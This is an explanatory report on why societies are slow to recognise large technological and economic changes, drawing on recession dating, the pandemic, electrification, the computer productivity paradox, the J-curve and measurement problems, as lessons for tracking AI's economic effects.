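# Why societies struggle to recognise sweeping technological change while it happens: lessons from globalization, social media and earlier technologies for monitoring AI

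## What it means to recognise a large change while it is happening

People who live through a large technological or economic change often misjudge it. Steam power, electricity, computers, trade with China and social media each changed work or daily life widely, and in each case many of the people best placed to notice were slow to see how much was changing. Experts have also announced upheavals that never came. Economists, historians and statisticians have studied both kinds of error, mostly one case at a time. The subject is more urgent now because governments, companies and researchers want to know whether artificial intelligence (AI) is changing the economy and society, and how soon they could tell.

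Several of the historical cases involve a general-purpose technology, meaning one that comes into use across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among the examples. Such a technology has little effect until it spreads from its first users to the rest of the economy or society, a process called diffusion. Trade with China is not a technology, but this report includes it because observers had the same trouble noticing its effects.

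### Prediction, recognition and attribution

Recognising a change means judging that it is happening now. Predicting it means saying that it will happen, and attributing it means showing that the technology, rather than something else, caused it. People can get one of these right and the others wrong. An engineer may foresee the mass use of a machine and fail to notice when it arrives, and a town may know that its factories are closing while economists argue over whether imports or automation closed them.

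Climate scientists have had to formally separate recognising a change from explaining it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the word "detection" for roughly what recognition means here. IPCC (2007) defines detection as demonstrating that the climate has changed "in some defined statistical sense", without giving a reason for the change. Attribution then establishes the most likely causes, with a stated level of confidence. The panel's more recent glossary defines attribution as weighing several causes against one another, so the result is usually an estimate of how much each cause contributed rather than a yes or no.

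Certainty about causes would require a controlled experiment, which nobody can run on the climate or a national economy. Researchers can only estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the technology, for instance by comparing places or occupations that the technology reached with others that it did not. A well-kept statistic can therefore establish that a change has happened without establishing its cause. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that monthly employment figures record what happened but not why. If the technology sector loses 57,000 jobs in a year, that does not show that AI coding tools displaced 57,000 software developers.

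### Five steps from a change to a response

Between the start of a large change and a response to it there are, in the usual order, five steps:

1. The change begins.
2. It leaves a trace in some record, such as a household survey, a payroll count or a company's internal files.
3. Someone connects the trace to its cause.
4. Enough people agree.
5. Someone acts.

Each step can fail separately. A technology may exist for decades before enough firms reorganise around it for any effect to appear. Statistics may then miss the effect, because they were designed for an older economy or because a national average offsets one region's losses with another's gains. Sometimes only a company can see the evidence, or the evidence is public but fits several explanations equally well. People may also grow so used to a new state of affairs that they stop regarding it as a change. The following sections discuss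 these failures in turn.

The recognition lag is the time between the start of a change and the point when the people who must respond accept that it is happening. The idea comes from economic policy. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman divided the delay in government responses to a downturn into three lags: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He noted that the first lag could be negative if forecasters were good enough for governments to act ahead of events. Given forecasters' record, he thought it better to rely on "as prompt an evaluation of the current situation as possible".

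Friedman also saw that some responses don't depend on anyone recognising the change. When people lose their jobs, they pay less tax and receive more in benefits, whether or not anyone has declared a downturn. A government can therefore build a response that skips the third and fourth steps. Downturns are unusually well suited to this, since they recur and lawmakers can write the remedy in advance. Building such a response is harder for a technology whose effects nobody has yet seen.

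### A recession that took a year to confirm

The American recession of 2007–2009 shows the lag clearly because one body is responsible for saying when recessions begin. The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee met on 28 November 2008. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) reported that activity had peaked, and the recession had begun, in December 2007, almost a year earlier.

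Some people had seen the recession much sooner. On 10 January 2008, forecasters at most of the big Wall Street investment banks thought that the economy was probably in a recession (Dimsdale, *Fed appears ready for another cut*, 2008). That same day Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, said that the Fed was "not currently forecasting a recession". In his speech, he called forecasting "even more difficult than usual" (Federal Reserve, 2008). On 27 February he told Congress that he expected very slow growth, possibly as low as 1.3% for the year, but still no recession (WFAE, *Bernanke Sees No Recession, but Big Challenge*, 2008).

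The length of the recognition lag therefore depends on whose recognition counts. The banks' forecasters took weeks. The committee took a year, but it sets no policy, so its date overstates the delay that mattered. The Fed did have to respond, and it had already cut interest rates by a percentage point over the four months before Bernanke's January speech. The fifth step had begun before the fourth was complete, because people can act on a risk without agreeing that it has materialised.

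The evidence was mixed for most of 2008. Payroll employment peaked in December 2007 and fell every month after that. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, fell slightly in the last quarter of 2007, then rose in each of the next two quarters on the estimates the committee had. A second measure of output, based on incomes, had peaked in the third quarter of 2007. Sales by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers kept rising until June 2008. Even on the day of the announcement, employment was only 1.2% below its peak, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Recession* (2008).

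The same has been true of other recessions. Econbrowser, an economics blog, cites a study in which GDP grew in 19 of 45 quarters that the NBER had classed as recession. An observer who ruled out a recession whenever GDP rose would have missed about two in five of those quarters.

The committee also waits on purpose. In NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008), issued when the recession was a few weeks old, it called its approach "retrospective". Before naming a peak, it wanted to be confident that activity had already fallen far enough to qualify as a recession, even if a recovery began at once. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) told Congress that an announcement could come a year or more after the fact. The committee's caution does not explain the whole delay, because analysts with no official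 chronology to protect also needed months of data. Fels (1968), in *The Recognition Pattern*, scored eleven business analysts on how they recognised the turning points of 1948 to 1961. Four of them reached an average score of 95 five months after the turn, and none reached it earlier.

### Misses and false alarms

The committee waits because it could declare a change that isn't happening or miss one that is. A judgement about whether a large change is under way has four possible outcomes, two correct and two mistaken.

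| | A large change is under way | No large change is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers raise the alarm** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **Observers dismiss it** | Miss | Correct dismissal |

On 10 January 2008 the Wall Street forecasters were in the upper left cell and the Fed's forecast was in the lower left. With the same evidence, an observer can usually make misses rarer only by accepting more false alarms. Requiring another quarter of data makes false alarms rarer but misses more common. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and it tends to arrive late.

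How much evidence to require before declaring a large change depends on the harm each kind of error would do. The committee that dates recessions is right to wait, because a late entry in its chronology does little harm, while having to withdraw one would damage its standing. A central bank that demanded the same certainty would begin to fight a recession about a year after it started. The evidence required should also depend on the base rate, which is how often the event has occurred among comparable cases. If only a few of the technologies that people call revolutionary turn out to be so, even a careful observer who declares one revolutionary will often be wrong.

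Timing makes the table harder to apply. A miss is a failure to recognise a change in time, so an observer who dismisses a change in February and accepts it in October has still missed it if the useful moment for action fell in between. False alarms are also hard to score. Someone who announced an upheaval that has not come may be wrong or early, and for a technology that diffuses over decades, the two can be hard to tell apart for a long time.

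### Why the pandemic was different

In the spring of 2020, hardly anyone had to wait for the dating committee to know that a recession had begun. In the week ending 21 March, 3.28 million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits, up from 282,000 the week before. The previous record in a series going back to 1967 was 695,000, in October 1982, according to CBS News' *Unemployment Claims Soared To 3.3 Million Last Week As Coronavirus Closes Businesses*. Unemployment reached 14.7% in April, according to IndustryWeek. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) came about four months after the February peak it identified. It set aside the usual requirement that a decline last more than a few months, because this one was so deep and broad. In *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?*, the economist Frankel (2020), who had sat on the committee in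 2008, remarked that the numbers led to the same conclusion as "looking out the window".

The size of the change was one reason. Every economic series fluctuates from week to week, and a change can be detected only if it stands out from that fluctuation. According to the IPCC, a real change in the climate can go undetected because it is weak relative to natural variation or because the chosen measure is insensitive to it. Neither problem applied to a weekly count that rose more than elevenfold. By contrast, a 1.2% fall in employment over most of a year can be disputed every month.

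Because the change was sudden, the week before gave a good estimate of what would have happened in the week of 21 March 2020 without the pandemic. Little else of national importance had changed in seven days. The same comparison doesn't work for a change that takes fifteen years, because over that time governments change policy, recessions come and go, the workforce ages and other technologies arrive. Any of these may have produced part of the effect.

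The cause was also known before the first claims arrived, because everyone had heard of the virus and the closures. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020), published five days after the week ended, both reported the rise and attributed it to COVID-19. Nearly every state that sent in comments had blamed the virus.

These advantages were large enough to make up for flawed data. The payroll survey, which the committee normally trusts most, counts anyone on paid leave as employed, so in March 2020 it overstated how many people were working. The committee noticed this, consulted a second survey that leaves such workers out, and reached the same conclusion. In a slower and smaller downturn, such an error could have hidden the turning point.

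The committee still took fifteen months to establish that the downturn had ended in April 2020 (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021*, 2021), so it had not simply become quicker. The downturn lasted two months, the shortest American recession on record, and was already over when the committee declared that it had begun. Because the 2020 episode combined size, suddenness and an obvious cause, it cannot show which of them would have been enough alone for quick recognition. Most technological change has had none of the three. In a study of AI and jobs, the AI company Anthropic draws the same contrast and suggests that AI may turn out less like the pandemic and more like the internet or the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports into the United States from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on jobs and places.

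### The trouble with hindsight

Steam, electricity, computers, Chinese imports and social media are standard examples because people chose them knowing that they had turned out to matter. Such a list will always suggest that the worried were right and the doubters complacent, since nobody thinks to include the cases where the doubters were right and little changed.

Statisticians call this selection bias, and climate researchers meet it whenever someone asks whether human activity caused a particular drought. IPCC authors explain that people ask this only about striking cases, which makes it hard to judge from the same observations how unusual the case was. Looking for false alarms as deliberately as for misses partly corrects the bias. The collection will still be uneven, because a forecast that came to nothing is easier to forget than one that came true.

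Hindsight also distorts our view of what people could have known. Statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes for years, so a turning point that is clear in the final version may not have been visible in the first. For this reason, Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, judges methods for spotting recessions on real-time data, meaning the figures as they stood when people had to decide. The Fed's forecast of February 2008 should be judged the same way. It allowed for almost no growth in the first half of the year, followed by a recovery. The GDP estimates available that December showed that output had edged up in each of the first two quarters. The Fed was wrong about the second half of the year and wrong that a recession had not begun, but its forecast for the first half was nearly right on GDP, the measure most people were watching.

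## Why a technology's effects can arrive decades after its invention

Official recognition of the 2007–2009 recession came about a year after the damage. The effects of a general-purpose technology, by contrast, can take decades to appear. For much of that time everyone can see the machines, but they have not yet done much to the economy. An observer who finds no large effects in those years has read the evidence correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that none will come.

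Economists usually illustrate this delay with electricity, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. David (1990) compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, when computers were spreading fast through American offices but productivity was barely growing. He wanted to show that something similar had happened before.

### Forty years from the power station to the surge

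David dates the first central power stations, which supplied electric light to many customers from one plant, to 1881. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* dates the first commercial one in the United States to September 1882. By the turn of the century, far-sighted engineers expected electricity to transform factories, shops and homes. Yet in 1899 only 3% of all American homes, and 8% of those in cities, had electric lighting.

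Factories were hardly further along. The table shows the electric share of the power capacity driving machinery in American manufacturing, using figures from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive |
|---|---|
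| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Productivity in American factories took off only in the 1920s. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it, grew by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, sped up at the same time. Factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work, according to figures collected by Devine in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

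The surge was also broad. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. A single invention in steel or car-making could not have caused this, so they looked for causes that affected nearly every factory.

Part of the delay arises because adoption is at first too slow to raise average productivity noticeably. Suppose that an electrified factory needs 20% less labour and capital for each unit of output, and that the share of production in such factories follows the table. The rise from 5% to 11% between 1899 and 1904 would then have increased average productivity by about 0.2% a year, too little to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. The rise from 50% to 80% in the 1920s would have added about 0.7% a year. David argues more generally that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after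 adoption passes the halfway mark.

But 0.7% a year is a small part of a surge of more than 5%. Even with a generous assumption about savings, the number of electrified factories cannot explain the surge. Other forces contributed, and each factory also began to gain much more from electricity than before.

### What factories had to change

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts that ran through the building. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, so owners stacked their factories on many floors around the engine, according to an account from the History News Network.

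Devine describes three stages in the move away from this system:

1. **Electric line shaft drive.** A large electric motor replaced the steam engine and turned the same long shafts.
2. **Group drive.** Several smaller motors each turned a shorter shaft, which served a group of machines.
3. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large motor saved little, because the building, the shafts and the order of work stayed the same. Group drive, in which each motor ran a group of machines, changed more, but firms often added the motors to their existing equipment, so they had more capital to pay for without having reorganised the work. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919. The decline began well before electricity mattered and continued through the years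 of group drive. It reversed in the 1920s, when output per unit of capital rose by about half.

Unit drive made the reversal possible because power could now be delivered anywhere a wire could reach. Engineers could arrange machines on a single floor in the order that materials passed through them, so workers no longer carried half-finished goods back and forth. Buildings could be lighter and cheaper because their walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafting. A manager could shut down one department for repairs or alterations while the rest of the plant kept running. The energy savings were small compared with these gains.

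Most of these gains required a new building, or at least a thorough rearrangement of the old one, but many old factories still made money and their owners had already paid for them. Suppose an old plant costs $90 to run per batch of goods, and a new one would cost $70 to run plus $30 a batch to pay for its construction. The new plant is the better technology, but the owner is right to keep the old one until it wears out or the owner needs more capacity to meet demand. David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to this calculation.

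Factories also needed cheap power from outside. Many generated their own electricity until 1914–1917, when the price of purchased power fell far enough for them to switch. Larger generators and longer transmission lines helped lower the price. Politics also helped, in a way that better electric motors could not have. Electricity companies largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which let investors finance networks that covered whole regions.

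Factories also needed different workers. A stoppage in a fast, continuous process cost more than one in a workshop, so employers wanted reliable people who would stay. They began to prefer high-school graduates, whom a generation of school reform had supplied by the time factories needed them. David and Wright think that the schools had taught few of the skills an electrified factory needed, but that a diploma showed an applicant could follow instructions and learn new routines.

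### How much of the surge was electricity?

David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to electricity. The First World War and then the laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50–70% higher relative to general prices than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave employers a reason to reorganise, whatever powered their machines. Businesses were also investing heavily in new plant. Devine reports another possible cause, the historian Alfred Chandler's "managerial revolution", in which salaried managers took over the coordination of large companies and used plant and staff more intensively.

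The best evidence for electricity's own role comes from comparing industries. Those that electrified more in the 1920s also gained more output from each unit of capital. This fits the account of unit drive but does not prove it, because an industry that built many new plants would have ended up with more motors and better-organised factories even if the motors contributed little to the organisation.

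The same pattern appeared in Britain, which had a very different economy. Britain built its national grid mostly between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Total factor productivity (TFP) in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before 1914. Capital became more productive in every group of industries, as it had in most American ones. British firms got through the change faster because they could copy what Americans had worked out. But productivity growth sped up far less than in America. David and Wright suggest this was because American firms had more experience with high wages, and because Britain's old apprenticeships were declining with no new training to replace them. How widely a technology has spread is therefore a poor guide to how much it will raise productivity.

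### Steam before it, computers after

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates its contribution to British labour productivity using growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of an input by its share of income, then adds the efficiency gains in the industries the technology transformed. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but until 1830 steam added only about 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This rose to about 0.2 points in 1830–1850 and peaked at about 0.4 points in 1850–1870, eighty years or more after the patent. Early engines burned so much coal that water power remained competitive in many places, and steam became cheap enough for general use only with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century.

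Watt's steam engine, the standard symbol of the Industrial Revolution, contributed almost nothing to the economy for its first sixty years. Even perfect national accounts would have shown this delay.

The most famous complaint was about computers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark became known as the productivity paradox. David reports that growth in American total factor productivity had indeed slowed, from about 1.4% a year between 1890 and 1966 to only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. He answered Solow that someone in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos.

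Computers were less common in 1987 than they seemed. They provided 0.56% of the services that businesses obtained from all their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By this measure, computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories at the start of the twentieth century.

Businesses also used computers much as factories had used group drive. Many bought personal computers but ran them as terminals for their mainframes, leaving most of the personal computers' capacity idle. People produced better-looking documents but changed little about how they organised work. As with electricity, the easiest changes came first, and they were seldom the ones that saved the most.

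Growth in output per hour in American private business then rose from about 1.5% a year in 1990–1995 to about 2.5% a year in 1995–1998, though economists took several years to agree that the trend had changed. The faster growth lasted roughly a decade.

Three cases with disputable starting dates are too few to show that the delays are shrinking. The delay was eighty years for steam and forty for electricity. For computers, it was about twenty-five years counted from the microprocessor of the early 1970s, but more than forty counted from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s.

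### The productivity J-curve

In each of these cases, firms did years of costly work before they saw much benefit. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this affects measured productivity.

When a firm buys a machine, the purchase counts as an investment in the national accounts. The machine is included in the economy's output in the year it is made and in its capital stock afterwards. When the firm's staff spend a year redesigning the work around that machine, the accounts include their hours but usually not what they produced. The redesign is also an investment, because the firm gives up output now to produce more later.

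Let *Y* be the output that the accounts record, *I* the value of the unrecorded investment, and *H* the hours worked. Measured labour productivity is *Y/H*, whereas the correct figure is *(Y + I)/H*. If *s* is the share of true output that goes unrecorded, so that *s = I/(Y + I)*, then:

*Y/H = (1 − s) × (Y + I)/H*

When firms spend a rising share of output, *s*, on reorganisation, measured productivity grows more slowly than true productivity. When *s* falls, measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. If *s* stays constant, measured productivity is too low but its growth rate is correct, so there is no J-curve.

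A hypothetical firm works 100,000 hours a year and produces goods worth £5 million. For three years it moves 4% of its hours from production to redesign. We can value the redesign at the output the firm gives up, £200,000 a year. Afterwards everyone returns to production, and the better layout raises output by 2%.

| | Before | Each year of redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in production | 100,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |
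| Hours in redesign | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Recorded output (*Y*) | £5.0m | £4.8m | £5.1m |
| Unrecorded investment (*I*) | 0 | £0.2m | 0 |
| Measured output per hour | £50 | £48 | £51 |
| Corrected output per hour | £50 | £50 | £51 |

Measured productivity falls by 4% when the redesign starts, although nobody has become less productive. When the redesign ends, measured productivity rises by more than 6%, from £48 to £51, although the true gain is 2%. On a graph, the measured line dips and then climbs above its starting point, forming a rough J.

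The measured level of total factor productivity (TFP), which the three economists studied, also ends up too high. The firm spent £600,000 on redesign and now earns an extra £100,000 a year from it, a return of about 17%. If that is normal for such a project, the gain is just the ordinary return on an investment. But the accounts don't record the investment, so they show the same labour and capital producing more, and the whole gain appears as an increase in efficiency.

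Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting unrecorded investment connected with computers and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. They inferred the size of this investment from the stock market, reasoning that investors who value a firm above its recorded assets are paying for assets that the accounts leave out. The estimate therefore depends on the investors' judgement, and in a bubble the same method would count capital that does not exist.

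### Telling a delay from a disappointment

A technology that needs thirty years of reorganisation before it raises productivity looks the same in the productivity statistics, for most of that time, as one that will never have much effect. The J-curve makes the two even harder to tell apart, because it means that even falling productivity could be a sign of success, and an enthusiast can use it to explain away any bad figure.

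Several economists in the 1990s doubted that computers were following the path of electricity. Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt objected that "the long run" was too vague to help anyone managing an economy, and that the transition might simply continue. Daniel Sichel thought computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. In his growth accounting for 1987–1993, hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned 0.9% of national income, while software grew by about 15% a year and earned 0.7%. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share gives a combined contribution to economic growth of about 0.26 percentage points a year. David acknowledged that this explained why the gains from computers were small, but it does not explain why growth in total factor productivity had collapsed.

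Jack Triplett objected to comparing computers with electricity. He argued that the price of computing power had fallen so much faster than the price of electricity that one technology's timetable was a poor guide to the other's. David replied that one should compare the two technologies at the same age. Electricity prices fell by only 1.3% a year in 1892–1902, but then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Sichel had estimated that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year in 1987–1993, which is within that range, though Triplett thought this figure understated the true fall. David's more persuasive argument was that prices did not determine the pace of adoption in either case. Firms took decades because they had to rebuild factories and retrain people, and they would have had to do this even if power had been cheaper.

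David's comparison of how fast electric motors and computers spread is weaker. The share of factory power that came from motors driving individual tools and machines grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. But his computer data ended in 1992, and he extended it by assuming that growth continued at its most recent rate. He also warned that such numerical matches are probably coincidences.

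David and Wright drew a weaker conclusion from the parallel between the dynamo and the computer than many people who have cited it. They wrote that history could show it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow. The path of a new technology depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make, so the dynamo's timetable cannot be applied to computers or AI. Productivity growth did later accelerate, which was consistent with their view, but this does not show that we should be as patient with every technology whose early results are weak.

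The paradox may also have had more than one cause. David thought that statisticians were missing some output, that enthusiasts had oversold computers, and that the transition was slow. He described the enthusiasts as long-sighted because they saw the distant future clearly but barely saw the obstacles just ahead. When the early promises failed, other people dismissed the technology altogether. Exaggerated predictions for the next five years can therefore lead people to overlook changes that arrive over the next thirty.

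The size of the slowdown is another reason the J-curve can explain only part of it. Unrecorded investment would have had to rise from nothing to about 27% of all output between 1966 and 1989 to make TFP growth of 1.4% a year look like 0.04% on its own. Businesses spent nowhere near that much on reorganising around computers.

To tell whether a technology's effects are delayed or simply small, an observer therefore needs evidence from inside firms. If a J-curve is under way, some firms should be spending heavily on redesign and training, and those that have finished should be doing better than similar firms that have not begun. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Paradox Lost?* (1996) found high returns to spending on information systems at individual companies, while national productivity growth still looked weak. If few firms are reorganising, or those that have reorganised show no gain after several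 years, productivity growth is probably low because the technology has so far done little.

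## What official statistics miss, and how long a change of trend takes to show

Evidence from inside firms is scarce, so most people who want to know whether a technology is changing the economy look at official productivity figures. These can be misleading even after the effects have begun, because statisticians may miss some of the new output and measured growth fluctuates so much that a change of trend can stay hidden for years.

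### The price of light

To calculate real output, statisticians divide what people spend by an index of prices. If spending on a product rises by 5% and its price by 3%, real output has grown by about 2%. Any error in the price index therefore carries over into measured output and productivity. If the index overstates inflation by one percentage point, measured growth will be about one point too low.

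New products often cause errors in official statistics. Statisticians tend to add them to the consumer price index many years after they go on sale, when the early price cuts are over, as Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) explain in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*. If a device's price falls from $1,000 to $200 before statisticians add it, the index leaves out the whole fall.

The economist William Nordhaus measured this kind of error for light, which is the same product whether it comes from a fire or a bulb. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kg of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and recorded the brightness of each with a light meter. Such measurements let him compare the price of light itself with the price of the things people bought to make it.

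The conventionally measured price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017). But each new kind of lamp was far more efficient than the last, so a given amount of light became much cheaper. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in light's price by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Together these figures imply that the true price fell to roughly a three-hundredth of its 1800 level. Over 192 years, the error averages nearly four percentage points a year.

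Light is an extreme case and a small part of household spending, so the same factor can't apply to the whole economy. Bresnahan and Gordon offer a rougher test for consumer goods in general, asking how much money a person would need to spend from the 1993 Sears mail-order catalogue to be as well off as with $1,000 to spend from the 1893 one. The answer according to official price indexes is more than $10,000, but Bresnahan and Gordon guess, without having measured it, that most people would settle for $3,000, $5,000 or $7,000. If the right answer were $5,000, the indexes would have overstated inflation by about 0.7 percentage points a year. That error would be too small to notice in one year's figures, but over a century it would hide half of the rise in living standards.

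The error may also grow during a large technological transition, when people most need accurate figures. David argues that new products appear faster in such periods, so statisticians using older methods fall further behind.

### How computers made American factories look healthy

American statisticians did adjust for quality for computers, and many people misread the result. Over several decades, manufacturing's real output grew at least as fast as the whole economy while its share of jobs shrank. *U.S. Manufacturing*, a Brookings Institution overview, remarked that such long trends seemed inconsistent with a sudden crisis. Yet manufacturing employment had fallen by 30% since 2000. Many observers concluded that the sector was healthy and that automation had replaced the workers.

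Houseman, Bartik and colleagues (2014) found in *Measuring Manufacturing* that one industry, computers and electronic products, accounted for the strong growth in manufacturing output. In most of manufacturing, real output had grown weakly or fallen. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment*, manufacturing output excluding computers had grown since 2000 at only 12% of the private-sector average.

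Suppose a factory makes 1,000 computers a year, and next year's model is 30% more powerful but costs the same. Statisticians will record a 30% rise in the factory's output. If the same people work the same hours, they will also record a 30% rise in labour productivity, although no machine has replaced anyone. If computers are a tenth of manufacturing and the rest does not grow, total manufacturing output will appear to grow by 3%.

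The adjustment was reasonable, since buyers did get more computing for their money. The mistake was to treat an average dominated by one industry as evidence about the others. The Upjohn Institute's *Is American Manufacturing in Decline?* summarises Houseman's view that automation had little to do with manufacturing's high productivity growth, and that globalization caused most of the weakness in its output. Anyone who relied on the national figure in the 2000s had a reason to dismiss a loss of jobs that Houseman's *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018) calls historically unprecedented.

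### Can free services explain slow growth?

GDP values most goods and services at the price people pay, so a free map or search engine adds almost nothing to it directly. National accounts treat the advertising that funds the service as a cost of producing whatever is advertised. A free service can reduce GDP if people stop buying the atlas or encyclopedia it replaces.

American productivity growth slowed after 2004, while smartphones and free online services were spreading. Some commentators suggested that statisticians were missing the new output. Chad Syverson tested this idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). He calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, the United States would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015, or over $9,000 per person. That is far more than any existing estimate of what free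 internet services were worth to their users.

Syverson also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology. Mismeasurement could explain even a modest share of the missing output only if the industries that make and support digital technology had grown several times faster than the official figures showed.

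These arguments are strong, but they concern only the slowdown. Free services may still have a great deal of value that GDP leaves out. Statisticians also missed part of the value of radio and television, which were free to their audiences long before the internet. An error that stays the same size lowers measured growth equally in every period, so it cannot create a false slowdown. For that, the understatement of annual growth would have to have increased by more than a percentage point after 2004.

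### How many quarters does it take?

Even a perfectly measured series fluctuates. Suppose that productivity growth, calculated each quarter and expressed as an annual rate, has averaged 1.5% for many years. Its standard deviation, *s*, is 3 percentage points, meaning that about two-thirds of quarters fall within 3 points of the average. (The 3 points are a round number for illustration.) A new technology then raises the true average by *d* points. The number of quarters, *n*, needed to detect the shift follows in four steps:

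1. Averaging reduces the noise. If the quarters are independent of one another, the average of *n* of them has a standard deviation of *s/√n*.
2. The observer chooses a threshold. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the average must exceed the old one by 1.645 × *s/√n* before the observer declares a change.
3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the new true average must lie a further 0.84 × *s/√n* above that threshold.
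4. The shift must therefore equal the sum of these two distances, *d* = (1.645 + 0.84) × *s/√n*. Solving for *n* gives:

*n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × s²/d²*

With *s* = 3, a shift of 1 point takes about 56 quarters (14 years) to detect, and a shift of 2 points takes about 14 quarters (three and a half years). Doubling the shift divides the wait by four because *d* is squared.

An observer who cannot wait that long can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

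| Chance of a false alarm | Quarters to detect a 1-point shift | Quarters to detect a 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 | 14 |
| 10% | 41 | 11 |
| 20% | 26 | 7 |

Accepting a one-in-five chance of a false alarm cuts the time needed to detect a 1-point shift by more than half, but detection still takes six and a half years. An observer who insisted on the 5% standard would probably have confirmed the 1990s acceleration, which was also about 1 point, only after it had ended.

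In practice the wait is usually longer, because the formula assumes that the observer knows the old average exactly. If the observer has to estimate it from 12 years (48 quarters) of data, a 2-point shift takes about 20 quarters to detect rather than 14. A 1-point shift never reaches an 80% chance of detection, because the estimate of the old average is too uncertain. The 5% false-alarm rate also applies only to a single test at a date chosen in advance. Repeating the test every quarter, or picking the starting date after seeing the figures, makes false alarms more likely.

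Quarters are not fully independent either. Overestimating output in one quarter tends to lower measured growth in the next, and because these errors partly cancel, a change of trend is easier to detect. Booms and recessions make it harder to detect because they last for many quarters. Growth also rises only gradually as a technology spreads, so the early quarters provide little evidence of a change.

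### The 1990s as they looked at the time

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, recognised the acceleration of the mid-1990s years before most forecasters. In July 1996 he told Congress that new technologies had fundamentally changed the American economy, and called the change "one of those rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events".

Official figures gave him little support. David reports that estimates published as late as May 1998 showed labour productivity growing by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, about half a percentage point less than between 1972 and 1988. Most of the years from 1988 to 1996 came before productivity growth accelerated, so the average could hardly have shown the change, but it gave forecasters no reason to expect one.

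In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), the economists Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams collected forecasts made at the time. Expectations of long-run growth barely moved until about 1999, then rose quickly over the next two years. They found that a simple rule described these forecasts well: whenever growth differed from the expected trend, forecasters moved their estimate of the trend by a small fraction of the difference. Suppose true growth jumps from 1.5% to 2.5% and forecasters close a tenth of the remaining gap each year. After five years they will expect only about 1.9%. Forecasters have reason to adjust slowly, because most surprises in productivity growth are temporary.

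By September 1996, unemployment was low enough for many economists to expect inflation to rise, and several of Greenspan's colleagues wanted higher interest rates. Greenspan doubted the official productivity figures because they did not fit what companies were reporting. If hourly pay rises by 3.5% and productivity by 1%, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 2.5%. Companies must then raise prices or accept lower profits, but inflation was steady and profits were strong.

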